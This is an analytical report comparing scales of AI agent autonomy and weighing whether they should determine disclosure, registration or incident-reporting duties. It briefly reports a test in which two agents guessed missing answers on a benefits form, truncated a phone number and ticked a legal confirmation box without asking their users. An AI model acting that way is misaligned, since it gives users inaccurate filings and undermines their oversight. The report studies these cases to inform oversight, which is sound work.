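# Levels of AI agent autonomy and whether they should trigger disclosure requirements

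## What agents do, and what autonomy and disclosure mean

An AI agent is software that runs on one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment to reach a goal. The environment may be a public website, a company's payment system or a set of servers, and the actions may be clicks, messages, payments or edits to a record. People already use agents to fill in forms and run business processes, with very different amounts of supervision. Some users approve every step, while others switch the agent on and read a report the next morning. An agent's autonomy is how far the people who build or set it up let it act without its user's involvement. Researchers and regulators have proposed scales that sort agents into levels of autonomy. Lawmakers could use these levels to decide when someone must disclose an agent to the people, websites or authorities it concerns.

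### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning how to make progress on a task, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and repeating. The report does not count a system without this loop as an agent. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, translates the model's output into an action, such as pressing a button or running a query, and feeds the result back to the model as new input. Unlike a script, which runs the same steps whatever happens, an agent can adjust its next plan when a step fails.

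*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an everyday example. A user asks the agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and files the claim in the company's expense system. The system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If the user agrees, it reads the policy and continues.

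Besides the model and the harness, this agent needs tools (the expense software) and an environment (the files and systems it can reach). Many agents also have memory, which the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a body of four UK regulators, describes in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) as stored data from past interactions and actions.

Permissions and approval steps limit what the agent does. Permissions determine what it can access, and an approval step makes it wait until a person agrees to the next action. Anthropic lets users mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

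Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, lets customers set its permissions and its run mode separately. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource, and the run mode determines whether it must ask before acting. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action, such as restarting an application, and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterwards. Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails and chat messages without it. Customers also choose the mode for each task, so the agent's autonomy depends on the task. The same agent can wait for approval during a production incident and act alone on daily health checks.

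### Four example agents

Four invented agents make the differences easier to follow.

| Agent | What starts it | What it can read and change | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form agent | Its user asks it to apply for a benefit | Reads the user's documents, fills in the application in a web browser, submits it | Once, before submission |
| Invoice agent | Each incoming email | Reads a company's invoices and pays them from the company's account | Never for invoices under 500 euros; a manager decides on larger ones |
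| Status monitor | Nothing in particular: it runs day and night | Reads data from servers without being able to change them; writes a log | Never |
| Credit assistant | A loan officer's request | Fetches an applicant's file and computes a score; cannot grant or refuse a loan | Every time: the officer asks for the score and decides on the loan |

Agents similar to the form agent are in use or being tested. Nava's *Form-Filling Assistant* completes benefit applications, which caseworkers then check and submit. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the 'human relationship'* (2025) describes a county project in which the caseworker gives the agent a client's name and the web address of the application. The agent looks up matching data in the county's case system and flags the fields it could not fill.

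An agent can do a lot before the user approves its work. In *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, Propel, a US company concerned with the social safety net, describes testing two consumer agents, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, on applications for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. The testers told the agents to fill in the forms without submitting them. They supplied a phone number with one digit too many, and both agents entered the first ten digits instead of asking. Both also guessed at missing answers and ticked a box confirming that the applicant had read a legal statement. This was an informal test with no real applicants, and newer agents may well do better. Still, it shows that one approval step at the end protects the user only against errors the user spots in the finished form.

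The status monitor resembles the read-only mode that Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* recommends for agents that only monitor. The credit assistant is a borderline case. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) counts fetching information as an action, which makes the assistant an agent. The DRCF also requires a system to use what it retrieves within a loop of planning and acting. Excluding the assistant on that ground would matter to a loan applicant, whose prospects depend on the score whether or not the assistant counts as an agent.

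### Autonomy, agency, capability and possible harm

Autonomy is easy to confuse with three other properties. Agency is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools, permissions and access. Capability is how well it performs tasks. Possible harm is how badly people could be affected if the agent went wrong or someone misused it. Possible harm covers only severity, while risk, as defined in *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, combines severity with probability.

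Feng and colleagues, whose scale runs from L1 to L5 according to the role left to the user, distinguish autonomy from agency. An agent that has only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but repeatedly stops for its user's feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

The example agents allow the same exercise for all four properties:

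- Autonomy: an engineer must now approve each routine entry before the status monitor adds it to the log. Its autonomy drops sharply, while its access, its skill and the little damage it could do stay as they were.
- Agency: the status monitor gets permission to restart one disused test server, still without approval. It can do more than before, but nobody depends on that server.
- Capability: the bank replaces the model in the credit assistant with one that predicts defaults more accurately. The assistant still runs only on request and reads the same files. A wrong score can still cost an applicant a loan; wrong scores just become rarer.
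- Possible harm: the form agent's user has it apply for a library card instead of a benefit, with every setting unchanged. A mistake now costs a second trip to the library, where before it could have cost the household its food money.

Other writers define these terms differently, which makes their claims about "autonomy" hard to compare. The governance framework in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capabilities" for the actions a system can carry out with its tools, which is agency in the sense above. Reid and colleagues call those actions the action space and use "agency" for the capacity to act purposefully. An experimental study, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), treats agency and autonomy as nearly interchangeable because autonomy is the only component of agency it varies. A more serious problem for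 regulators is that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A law that used such a test to measure autonomy would cover the most skilful agents, including those that stop for approval at every step.

In practice, these properties are linked. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for companies in which an agent's capability sets a ceiling on its autonomy, and a risk assessment determines how far below that ceiling it must stay. Autonomy is also linked to harm, since more autonomy means less frequent or weaker oversight, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out. If the company raised the invoice agent's limit from 500 to 5,000 euros, the agent would gain autonomy, and the largest wrong payment it could make without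 a manager seeing it would grow tenfold.

Yet a more autonomous agent can have less impact than a less autonomous one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's causal impact on its environment separately from its autonomy, and they give agents that can only observe a zero for impact, however independently they run. That zero covers only direct effects. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent that only gives advice can still worsen the decisions of the people it advises. The credit assistant can do this if a busy officer trusts a bad score.

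There is some evidence that such reversals occur in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports scores that Claude gave to 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent). Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, where a risk of 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong. Automated checks of system health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records for users who asked for them averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These two groups closely resemble the status monitor and the credit assistant. The scores are a model's judgments, which Anthropic treats as comparative indicators, and some of the calls may have been simulations. The researchers also chose both groups as extreme cases, so the figures show that such combinations exist but not how common they are.

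### Who is involved

The provider is the company that builds an agent and offers it to others, often on top of another company's model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work. A firm that builds an agent for itself is both. Under the *Article 3* definitions, people who use an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity are not deployers. Someone who applies for benefits at home with the form agent is therefore only a user, but if a county's caseworkers used the same agent, the county would be its deployer.

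Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services, which can be another AI agent. In the invoice example, the company made the standing request, and the manager is the user who answers when the agent stops. The supplier whose email starts each run is not the user, because the supplier asked for payment and may not know that an agent exists.

A third party is a person, website or firm that an agent deals with and that did not choose to use it. The supplier, the loan applicant and the benefits agency whose website the form agent visits are all third parties. The agency is a public body, but "authority" here means only a body that supervises providers and deployers. There may be several authorities. The DRCF gives the example of a retail assistant that could concern the UK's regulators for data protection, communications, financial services and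 competition at once.

### Kinds of disclosure duty

A disclosure duty is any legal duty to give information about an agent. These duties differ in who must inform whom, about what, and when.

People receive notice at or before their first contact with an AI system. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's rules for AI systems cover them. One of those rules, in force since 2 August 2026, requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI. The notice doesn't have to include anything else, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* notes that providers may omit it where the fact is obvious. If the company let the invoice agent email suppliers about missing order numbers, suppliers would learn from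 the notice that they were dealing with AI.

Identification to a website informs the site's operator when an agent visits the site or sends something through it. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* proposes a voluntary standard under which every application prepared with an agent is marked as AI-assisted. California's benefits site already supports such a mark. Identification is hard to enforce because, as Reid and colleagues warn, an undeclared agent can use the pages meant for humans.

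Public documentation is for anyone to read. The provider publishes it when the agent goes on sale and updates it afterwards. It could usefully list the actions for which the agent waits for approval. Microsoft already publishes that information for its agent, including the fact that the approval buttons do not cover emails.

Filing or registration is disclosure to an authority, usually before the agent reaches the market. The AI Act requires providers of most of the listed high-risk systems to register themselves and the system in an EU database (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 49 Registration*). *Annex VIII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the required information, starting with the provider's name, address and contact details.

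Incident reports also go to an authority, but the provider or deployer files them only after something has gone wrong. They mainly describe the harm that occurred. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

Drafting such a duty requires choosing a trigger, the fact that makes the duty apply, and deciding how much must be disclosed. The question is whether an agent's autonomy level should determine either one. If the level alone determined which agents companies must register, the status monitor would be in the database and the credit assistant would not, although only the credit assistant's mistakes can lead to someone being wrongly refused a loan. If every agent involved in lending had to be registered instead, the level could still determine the length of the entry. A bank whose agent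 granted loans without an officer, for example, might have to add who can stop it and how. The law could also ignore levels for both purposes and at most require the provider to state the level as one fact among others.

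## How scales of autonomy define their levels

If a disclosure requirement starts at a certain level of autonomy, the agents it covers depend on the scale that defines the level. Researchers and regulators have published many autonomy scales since 2023. The scales share numbers and names for their levels but measure different things, so one agent can rank near the top of one scale and in the middle of another. Several are based on older work on remote-controlled machines and automated cars.

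### Undersea vehicles and cars

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways for people and computers to share control of undersea vehicles. Nobody yet had robots that could do a one-off undersea job alone, so they recommended adding modest computer aids and leaving the planning and the decisions to people. Their ten levels describe the options open to a designer. Later researchers usually cite a shortened version:

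1. The computer offers no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always reports to the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports only if the person asks.
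9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Up to level 4, the computer prepares more and more of the choice. At levels 5 and 6 it also acts, but the person can still stop it beforehand. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in reporting, so a computer at level 8 can do no more than one at level 7, but its operator hears less about what it does. This early scale therefore already used disclosure to the operator to help define its levels.

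*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates automation separately for four functions, rather than on a single list: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic. In the credit assistant, fetching the file and computing the score are automatic once the officer asks, while deciding on the loan and granting it are manual. The model was meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far. Its main criteria were the effects on the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill.

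Several agent scales copy J3016, a standard for driving automation from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). It has six levels, and US crash-reporting rules already refer to them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the levels, and their summary amounts to five questions, each of which separates one level from the next:

- SAE Level 0 or 1: does the vehicle have an automated system that assists the driver, for instance with steering?
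- SAE Level 1 or 2: does it combine several automated functions, while the driver stays engaged?
- SAE Level 2 or 3: can it handle all aspects of driving under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take control?
- SAE Level 3 or 4: under such conditions, can it manage without any intervention by a driver?
- SAE Level 4 or 5: can it do so under all conditions?

These questions also mix several variables. The low levels differ in how many functions the car performs, SAE Levels 3 and 4 differ in what the driver must be ready to do, and Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where and when the car can drive. On a road where both can drive, an SAE Level 5 car is no more independent of its passengers than an SAE Level 4 car. Mixing these variables causes few problems for cars because driving is a single activity whose parts and conditions engineers can list, but nobody has such a list for an agent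 with a web browser and a company's payment system.

### The user's role: Feng, McDonald and Zhang

Feng and colleagues try to avoid the mixture by basing all five levels on one criterion, the user's role when interacting with the agent.

| Level | User's role | What the agent decides | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | How to do a subtask that the user hands over; it may suggest other actions | Does the planning; calls up the agent or approves its suggestions before it acts |
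| L2 | Collaborator | How to do its share of a jointly planned job | Edits the plan and the agent's work; can take over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | How to plan and do most of the job, and when to ask for advice | Gives feedback and preferences, requests changes, can pause the agent; may have no way to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Everything except consequential actions and obstacles it cannot get past | Approves or rejects; can specify beforehand which actions need approval; supplies missing passwords |
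| L5 | Observer | Everything | Reads activity logs; can shut the agent off |

They illustrate the levels with one imagined agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same throughout. Its user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At L1, the user searches for reports and datasets while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a page when asked. At L2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user rewrites it, assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. When the agent reaches a paywall, it tells the user, who decides that it can skip the article. At L3, the user can no longer edit the plan directly, so they comment on it and the agent writes a new version.

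L3 and L4 agents differ in what they ask of the user. When writing a report, an L3 agent asks for the user's knowledge and preferences, so it may ask what the report should achieve. An L4 agent chooses the style and format itself, such as a casual document with bullet points, and asks only for confirmation. It shows the user its plan without seeking comments, and it skips articles it cannot open. It stops only when it needs something like a password, cannot resolve a failure or reaches an action that requires approval.

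At L5 the agent never waits for an answer. When blocked, it keeps trying or changes its approach, and it eventually delivers a complete report with its own analysis and figures. The user can follow the work in the logs but cannot correct it, only stop all activity with an emergency switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though they make an exception for closed environments such as simulations. Their June 2025 examples include the software agent Devin at L4 and The AI Scientist, an automated research system, at L5.

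L5 is much narrower than "runs without supervision". The invoice agent can pay small invoices for weeks without anyone's involvement, but it is still L4 because a large invoice would make it stop for the manager.

Some designs fit neither L4 nor L5. For example, an agent might accept new instructions while it runs but never ask for anything. It would lack the approval requests that L4 requires and give the user more control than L5 allows. Another agent might announce each payment and make it a day later unless someone objects. That design is just as hard to place, although it matches Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 exactly.

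Another difficulty is that the user need not be human. If the bank replaced its loan officer with a second agent that requested scores and granted loans, the credit assistant would remain at L1 because its user would still invoke it each time. But no person would take part in the decision. A law meant to protect loan applicants would have to account for the whole chain of agents.

### What other scales measure

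*Defining AI Agents* sorts autonomy scales by whether they measure the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Other scales track the agent's initiative or the model's control over the program it runs in.

The scale that the DRCF published on 31 March 2026 ranks agents mainly by how much initiative they take. A "tool" does only what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising a document. An "assistant" plans a few steps and proposes the next move, but leaves the user to carry it out. An "operator" handles a limited workflow, such as an expense claim, from start to finish once the user has authorised it. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

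The DRCF cites Feng and colleagues in a footnote to this scale, although its names and variable differ from theirs. On the DRCF's scale, memory, tool use and coordination increase along with initiative, and the DRCF describes the result as levels of "autonomy and sophistication". The status monitor does not fit this scale because it starts its checks unprompted, which should put it near the top, but coordinates nothing and manages no resources. No UK duty depends on its level, because the DRCF presents the paper as a basis for debate and not as an indication of any regulator's policy.

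Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels and measure the share of tasks that a system does alone. They treat autonomy as one of four dimensions on which agents differ, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality. At A.0, the system acts only as its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates. It does one automated task at A.1 and a range of them at A.2, where the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it does all tasks without oversight.

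The invoice agent meets two of these definitions. It pays most invoices alone and leaves the critical ones to a manager, which fits A.3. It also does everything alone in certain circumstances, when the invoice is under 500 euros, which fits A.4. The share of tasks it does alone also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Paying an invoice can count as one task, or as four if reading, matching, checking and transferring count separately.

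Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, name their levels after the AI's role. Level 0 means no AI. The AI is a tool at level 1, a consultant that contributes only when a person calls on it at level 2, and an equal collaborator at level 3. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance or does subtasks, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous "agent". The scale classifies styles of interaction, whereas Sheridan's work, in their view, looks at how much control the designer gives up to the computer. They add that greater capability makes higher levels possible but does not require anyone to use them.

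Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous AI, their level 5, to act without continuous oversight but to know when to consult humans. On Feng and colleagues' scale, by contrast, an agent that consults its user is by definition below L5.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, classify the software itself. They measure the model's control over program flow, meaning which steps the software runs and in what order:

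- Simple processor: the program displays the model's answer, and the answer has no effect on what runs next.
- Router: the model's answer determines which of two prepared paths the program takes.
- Tool call: the model determines how a function runs, for example by choosing a tool and the inputs for it.
- Multi-step agent: the model determines which of the existing functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue.
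- Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

One could often place a system on this scale by reading its code, without watching anyone use it. But the scale doesn't separately account for approval steps, so a multi-step agent that waits for a person before every step is in the same category as one that never waits. Even an assistant that writes a short program, shows it to its user and runs it only after a yes would count as fully autonomous under the table's wording, while Feng and colleagues could place it as low as L1. The accompanying text is narrower. It refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", so a provider could argue that a restricted workspace keeps the assistant out of the top category.

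*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also starts from the car levels and focuses on decisions made independently of a human teammate. At level 2 a machine acts alone on well-defined subtasks, as a robot vacuum does. At level 3 it also decides when to hand control back, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At level 4 it works continuously, and a person can override it. At level 5 it is fully autonomous in all conditions.

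*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent emails, managed files and ran commands on a computer by themselves. It places them at Mirsky's level 2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. Under this definition, better judgment about their own limits would have raised their level even if they had acted alone just as often. A registration duty that began at Mirsky's level 3 would therefore exempt such agents because they are poor at recognising when they need help.

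Specialised fields have their own scales. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts J3016 to agents that manage, prepare and analyse data. Its levels depend on who is in charge of the work and who is responsible for it. At level 3, the agent designs the whole workflow while people supervise. At level 4, the agent works without human supervision and finds the problems worth investigating. For chemistry laboratories, *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) defines level 4 as choosing and running experiments within a predefined safe domain, guided by automated measurements.

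### Clashes between the scales

The table compares the main scales. The DRCF and Mitchell and colleagues name their levels but, unlike the others, don't number them, so the last column gives the fourth level from the bottom.

| Scale | What it measures | Levels, lowest first | "Level 4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How far the computer decides, acts and reports | 1 to 10 | The computer recommends one option; the person decides |
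| SAE J3016 | Functions automated, the driver's part, driving conditions | SAE Level 0 to 5 | The car drives under specific conditions without driver intervention |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer | The user approves consequential actions |
| DRCF | Mainly initiative | Tool, assistant, operator, collaborator, autonomous actor | The agent starts work itself; a person approves high-impact decisions |
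| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Share of tasks done alone | No, restricted, partial, intermediate, high, full autonomy (A.0 to A.5) | The system does all tasks alone in certain circumstances |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role in the interaction | No AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert, agent (0 to 5) | The AI leads; a person guides it or does subtasks |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over program flow | Simple processor, router, tool call, multi-step agent, fully autonomous agent | The model determines which existing functions run, and when |
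| Mirsky | Decisions made independently of a human teammate | No autonomy, support, occasional, limited, constrained full, full autonomy (0 to 5) | The agent works continuously; a person can override it |
| Zhu and colleagues | Who is in charge and responsible | No autonomy, assistance, partial, conditional, high, full autonomy (0 to 5) | The agent works without human supervision |

The scales' level names conflict as much as their numbers. "Operator" refers to the user at the lowest level of Feng and colleagues' scale, but to the agent at the middle level of the DRCF's. If a provider disclosed that its product works "at operator level", some readers would conclude that the user directs every step, and others that the product submits expense claims by itself. OpenAI also sold a browser agent called Operator, which Feng and colleagues put at L2, the collaborator level.

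"Collaborator" is the second level in Feng and colleagues' scale and the fourth in the DRCF's. Feng and colleagues could name products at that level in June 2025, whereas the DRCF called its collaborator level "still mostly theoretical" nine months later. Both can be right because the two scales define the term differently. "Consultant" refers to the user at L3 of Feng and colleagues' scale but to the AI at level 2 of Morris and colleagues'. Morris and colleagues also reserve "agent" for their top level, so much of the software now sold as agents would not count as agents on their scale.

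If a law required providers to register every agent "at level 4 or above", the agents it covered would depend on the scale used. A form agent that fills in an application unattended but waits for its user's approval before submitting it is at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, so its provider would have to register it. On Zhu and colleagues' scale, agents reach level 4 only when they work without human supervision, so the form agent would be exempt. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, even a program that only recommends one option would be covered. The law would have to name its scale, or providers could choose one that exempts them.

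A law that names a scale would also need to specify which edition applies, because a later revision could change the boundaries between levels without a legislative vote. It would probably have to define some of the scale's terms as well. L4, for example, depends on what counts as a "consequential" action, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have difficulty identifying which actions are consequential.

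Carmakers and their regulators have a common standard. But for agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find no standard way of classifying autonomy, and Mitchell and colleagues find no consensus on what each level should contain. Lawmakers could also do without a scale and write the deciding fact into the law, such as an agent's ability to make a payment without a person's agreement.

### Whether autonomy is a single quantity

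All these scales assume that agents can be ranked from less to more autonomous. The four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues separated (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) give a reason to doubt this. The credit assistant automates the first two functions and leaves the others manual. Suppose the bank has another agent whose only task is to transfer the money after an officer has gathered the facts, assessed them and approved the loan. Each agent automates a function that the other leaves manual, so the four functions alone don't show which agent is more autonomous.

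An agent is clearly more automated than another if it scores at least as high on all four functions and higher on at least one. Neither the credit assistant nor the transfer agent meets that test against the other. Giving each agent a single level would require adding up its scores, and the result would depend on the weights. If all functions count equally, the credit assistant leads by 2 to 1. If acting counts three times as much as each other function, the transfer agent leads by 3 to 2. No fact about the two agents determines which weighting is correct. The choice depends on the assessor's concern, so analysis should count heavily if that concern is influence on loan decisions, and action should if it is money leaving the bank.

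Measuring only the user's involvement doesn't fully solve the problem, because involvement also has several parts. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user's control falls steadily from L1 to L5, but communication is most frequent at L2, where user and agent constantly exchange work. They communicate less at L1, where the agent waits to be called. If involvement were measured by how often they communicate, the L1 agent would count as more autonomous than the L2 agent.

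The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has a more basic objection to scales like Sheridan and Verplank's, which suggest that people lose control as automation increases. He maintains that a system can have a lot of both. For example, if the company delayed every automatic payment by a day and gave the manager a button to cancel it, the manager would have more control, but the invoice agent would still pay all the small invoices without asking. Morris and colleagues cite Shneiderman's view and regard it as compatible with their own.

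An agent's autonomy can also change from one moment to the next. Mirsky describes an earlier proposal in which a robot selects its level according to how expert its user seems. Microsoft's cloud agent also has no single level, because customers choose a run mode for each task. A level may therefore describe an agent's work on one task for one user, and a register that listed one level per product would omit this variation.

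Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have also questioned how well levels predict what operators do. David Kaber suggested that models of types and levels of automation may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems. The models are based on how people process information, and in Kaber's view the outcome depends on more than that. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed. They found the discrepancy between the models' predictions and real-life observations frustrating, and wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face.

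This criticism concerns predictions, so the levels still work as descriptions. An L4 agent stops for approval whether or not the approver reads the request. But a lawmaker who chose a threshold on the grounds that approvers catch mistakes would be relying on a prediction about approvers, and the level's name is not evidence for that prediction. Feng and colleagues themselves warn of meaningless rubber-stamping at L4.

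*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined a range of automation levels in a dynamic control task. It describes the case for intermediate levels, which is that they keep operators involved, so the operators know what is going on and perform better than people whom automation has cut out of the loop. This is a good reason to distinguish more levels than just human and machine control, but it doesn't show that the levels form a single scale.

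Zhu and colleagues defend levels on practical grounds. "Self-driving" used to cover everything from driver assistance to high autonomy, and in their view J3016 gave users, engineers, regulators and insurers a common language for a car's limits and for liability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that without gradations, a regulator would hold very different agents to the same standards, burdening some needlessly and leaving others with too little oversight. They also partly accept the objection about dimensions, so they score efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately.

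The defence is most convincing when the scale covers one kind of action. For payments, the order of the levels is hard to dispute: a person makes the payment, the agent makes it after approval, the agent makes it unless someone objects in time, or the agent makes it and nobody can intervene. The invoice agent has one level for invoices under 500 euros and a lower level for the rest. Combining the two into a level for the whole agent again requires choosing weights. A law could avoid that choice by requiring disclosure for payments the agent makes without approval.

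## How an agent is assigned to a level

If a company has to report its agent's level, someone must determine that level and an authority needs a way to check it. Both can rely on the provider's statements, public documents, the agent's code, tests or records of use. These sources can indicate different levels for the same agent, because some show what its builders intended and others show what it does in practice.

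### Declarations and public documents

The easiest method is to ask the people who built the agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes a questionnaire for organisations that create their own agents. The respondent selects the level from L1 to L5 that fits best. L1 and L2 count as low risk and L3 and L4 as medium, while L5 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers regardless of the other answers. Builders know their design better than outsiders do, but the top tier brings stricter controls, including third-party validation, so a builder who hesitates between L4 and L5 has a reason to choose L4.

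A signed declaration backed by documents is somewhat better. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard profile for each agent that a financial firm deploys. At the lowest level of assurance, a tool compiles the profile from the firm's documents and settings without running the agent, and a named owner signs it. Even this can expose contradictions, such as a policy that describes an agent as read-only when its login allows changes. At the next level the firm tests the agent, and at the highest level an independent assessor tests it.

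Outsiders can assign an agent to a level using what its provider publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 products from documentation, websites and demonstrations, without running experiments or analysing code. Products often got a range of levels; Claude Code, for example, spans L1 to L4 depending on its mode. For platforms where customers build their own agents, the raters assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily configure. This method doesn't require providers to cooperate, but it shows only which settings exist, not which ones customers choose.

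### Inspecting the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score agents by reading the software around the model. They developed the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. The method gives an agent one of three scores on each of five attributes, which are grouped into impact and oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
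|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Impact: environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | An isolated container, so the agent cannot directly change the machine it runs on | Access to both the internet and the local machine |
| Oversight: orchestration | The order of interactions is fixed | Flexible, with a limit on the number of interactions | No limit |
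| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Inspectors mostly look for particular settings, such as the one in AutoGen that controls whether an agent waits for human input always, only when deciding whether to end the job, or never. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight got the highest score for actions because they could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest score for not consulting a user.

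Inspection is safe and takes few resources because nobody has to run the agent. It can also distinguish an approval step enforced by software from an instruction to ask first, which the model might not follow. If the payment software refuses any transfer above 500 euros without a manager's consent, the invoice agent cannot make such a transfer on its own, however its model behaves.

However, the method doesn't produce a single level, and its two impact attributes measure agency rather than autonomy. The status monitor would get a middle score for actions and the highest score for human involvement, and someone would still have to weigh the two scores against each other. Inspectors also need the code, which most providers keep secret, and the deployer's settings, which may override the code.

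Systems of several agents are hard to score even with full access. Two of the ten applications each had one sub-agent that involved a person and others that worked without one, yet one application got the highest autonomy score for human involvement and the other got the lowest. The person may be only a fallback in one and the main source of input in the other, but that depends on how people use the system, which is hard to tell from code. Cihon and colleagues also doubt whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several searches is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every click. They think the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

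### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses the interaction between user and agent. They propose an assisted evaluation, in which the agent works on a set of test tasks while a user stands by to help. The user can be a person or another AI agent. The evaluators choose a success threshold T and proceed as follows:

1. The agent does the tasks without any help. If it reaches T, it is L5.
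2. If it falls short, the user starts to give the help typical of L4, such as approving or rejecting actions. If that isn't enough, the next round adds the advice typical of L3, and so on.
3. When the agent reaches T, the evaluators use the record of the user's involvement to determine the level.

An agent may need five rounds before it qualifies as L1. To save money, evaluators can start at the level they expect and then add or remove help.

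Suppose T is 80%. An agent completes 55% of the tasks alone, 72% with approvals and 84% when it can also consult the user, so it is L3. The provider then switches to a stronger model but keeps the same interface, tools and opportunities to consult the user. The new version completes 82% alone, so it is L5.

This result is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy as a matter of design. In the example, the level rose by two because the model improved, while the design stayed the same. Changing the threshold can shift the level just as much. The first version would be L4 if T were 70% and L5 if T were 50%. The test therefore measures capability, at least in part. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) makes this more explicit by defining an agent's autonomy level as the hardest class of tasks that the agent completes above a set success rate.

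An approval step does affect the test result when it is binding. If the form agent cannot submit an application without its user's consent, it will fail every task in the first round, however good its model is, so it can reach L4 at most. In effect, the test assigns the highest level that the design permits and at which the agent is competent enough.

That is a serious flaw for a disclosure law. The first version in the example can run unattended, and some customers will use it that way even though it fails 45% of the tasks. It is L3 under the test, so a disclosure duty that begins at L4 would exempt it because it makes so many mistakes. The problem is worse for an incompetent agent that has no way to ask for help. It would fail every round and never be assigned a level, although it is L5 by definition.

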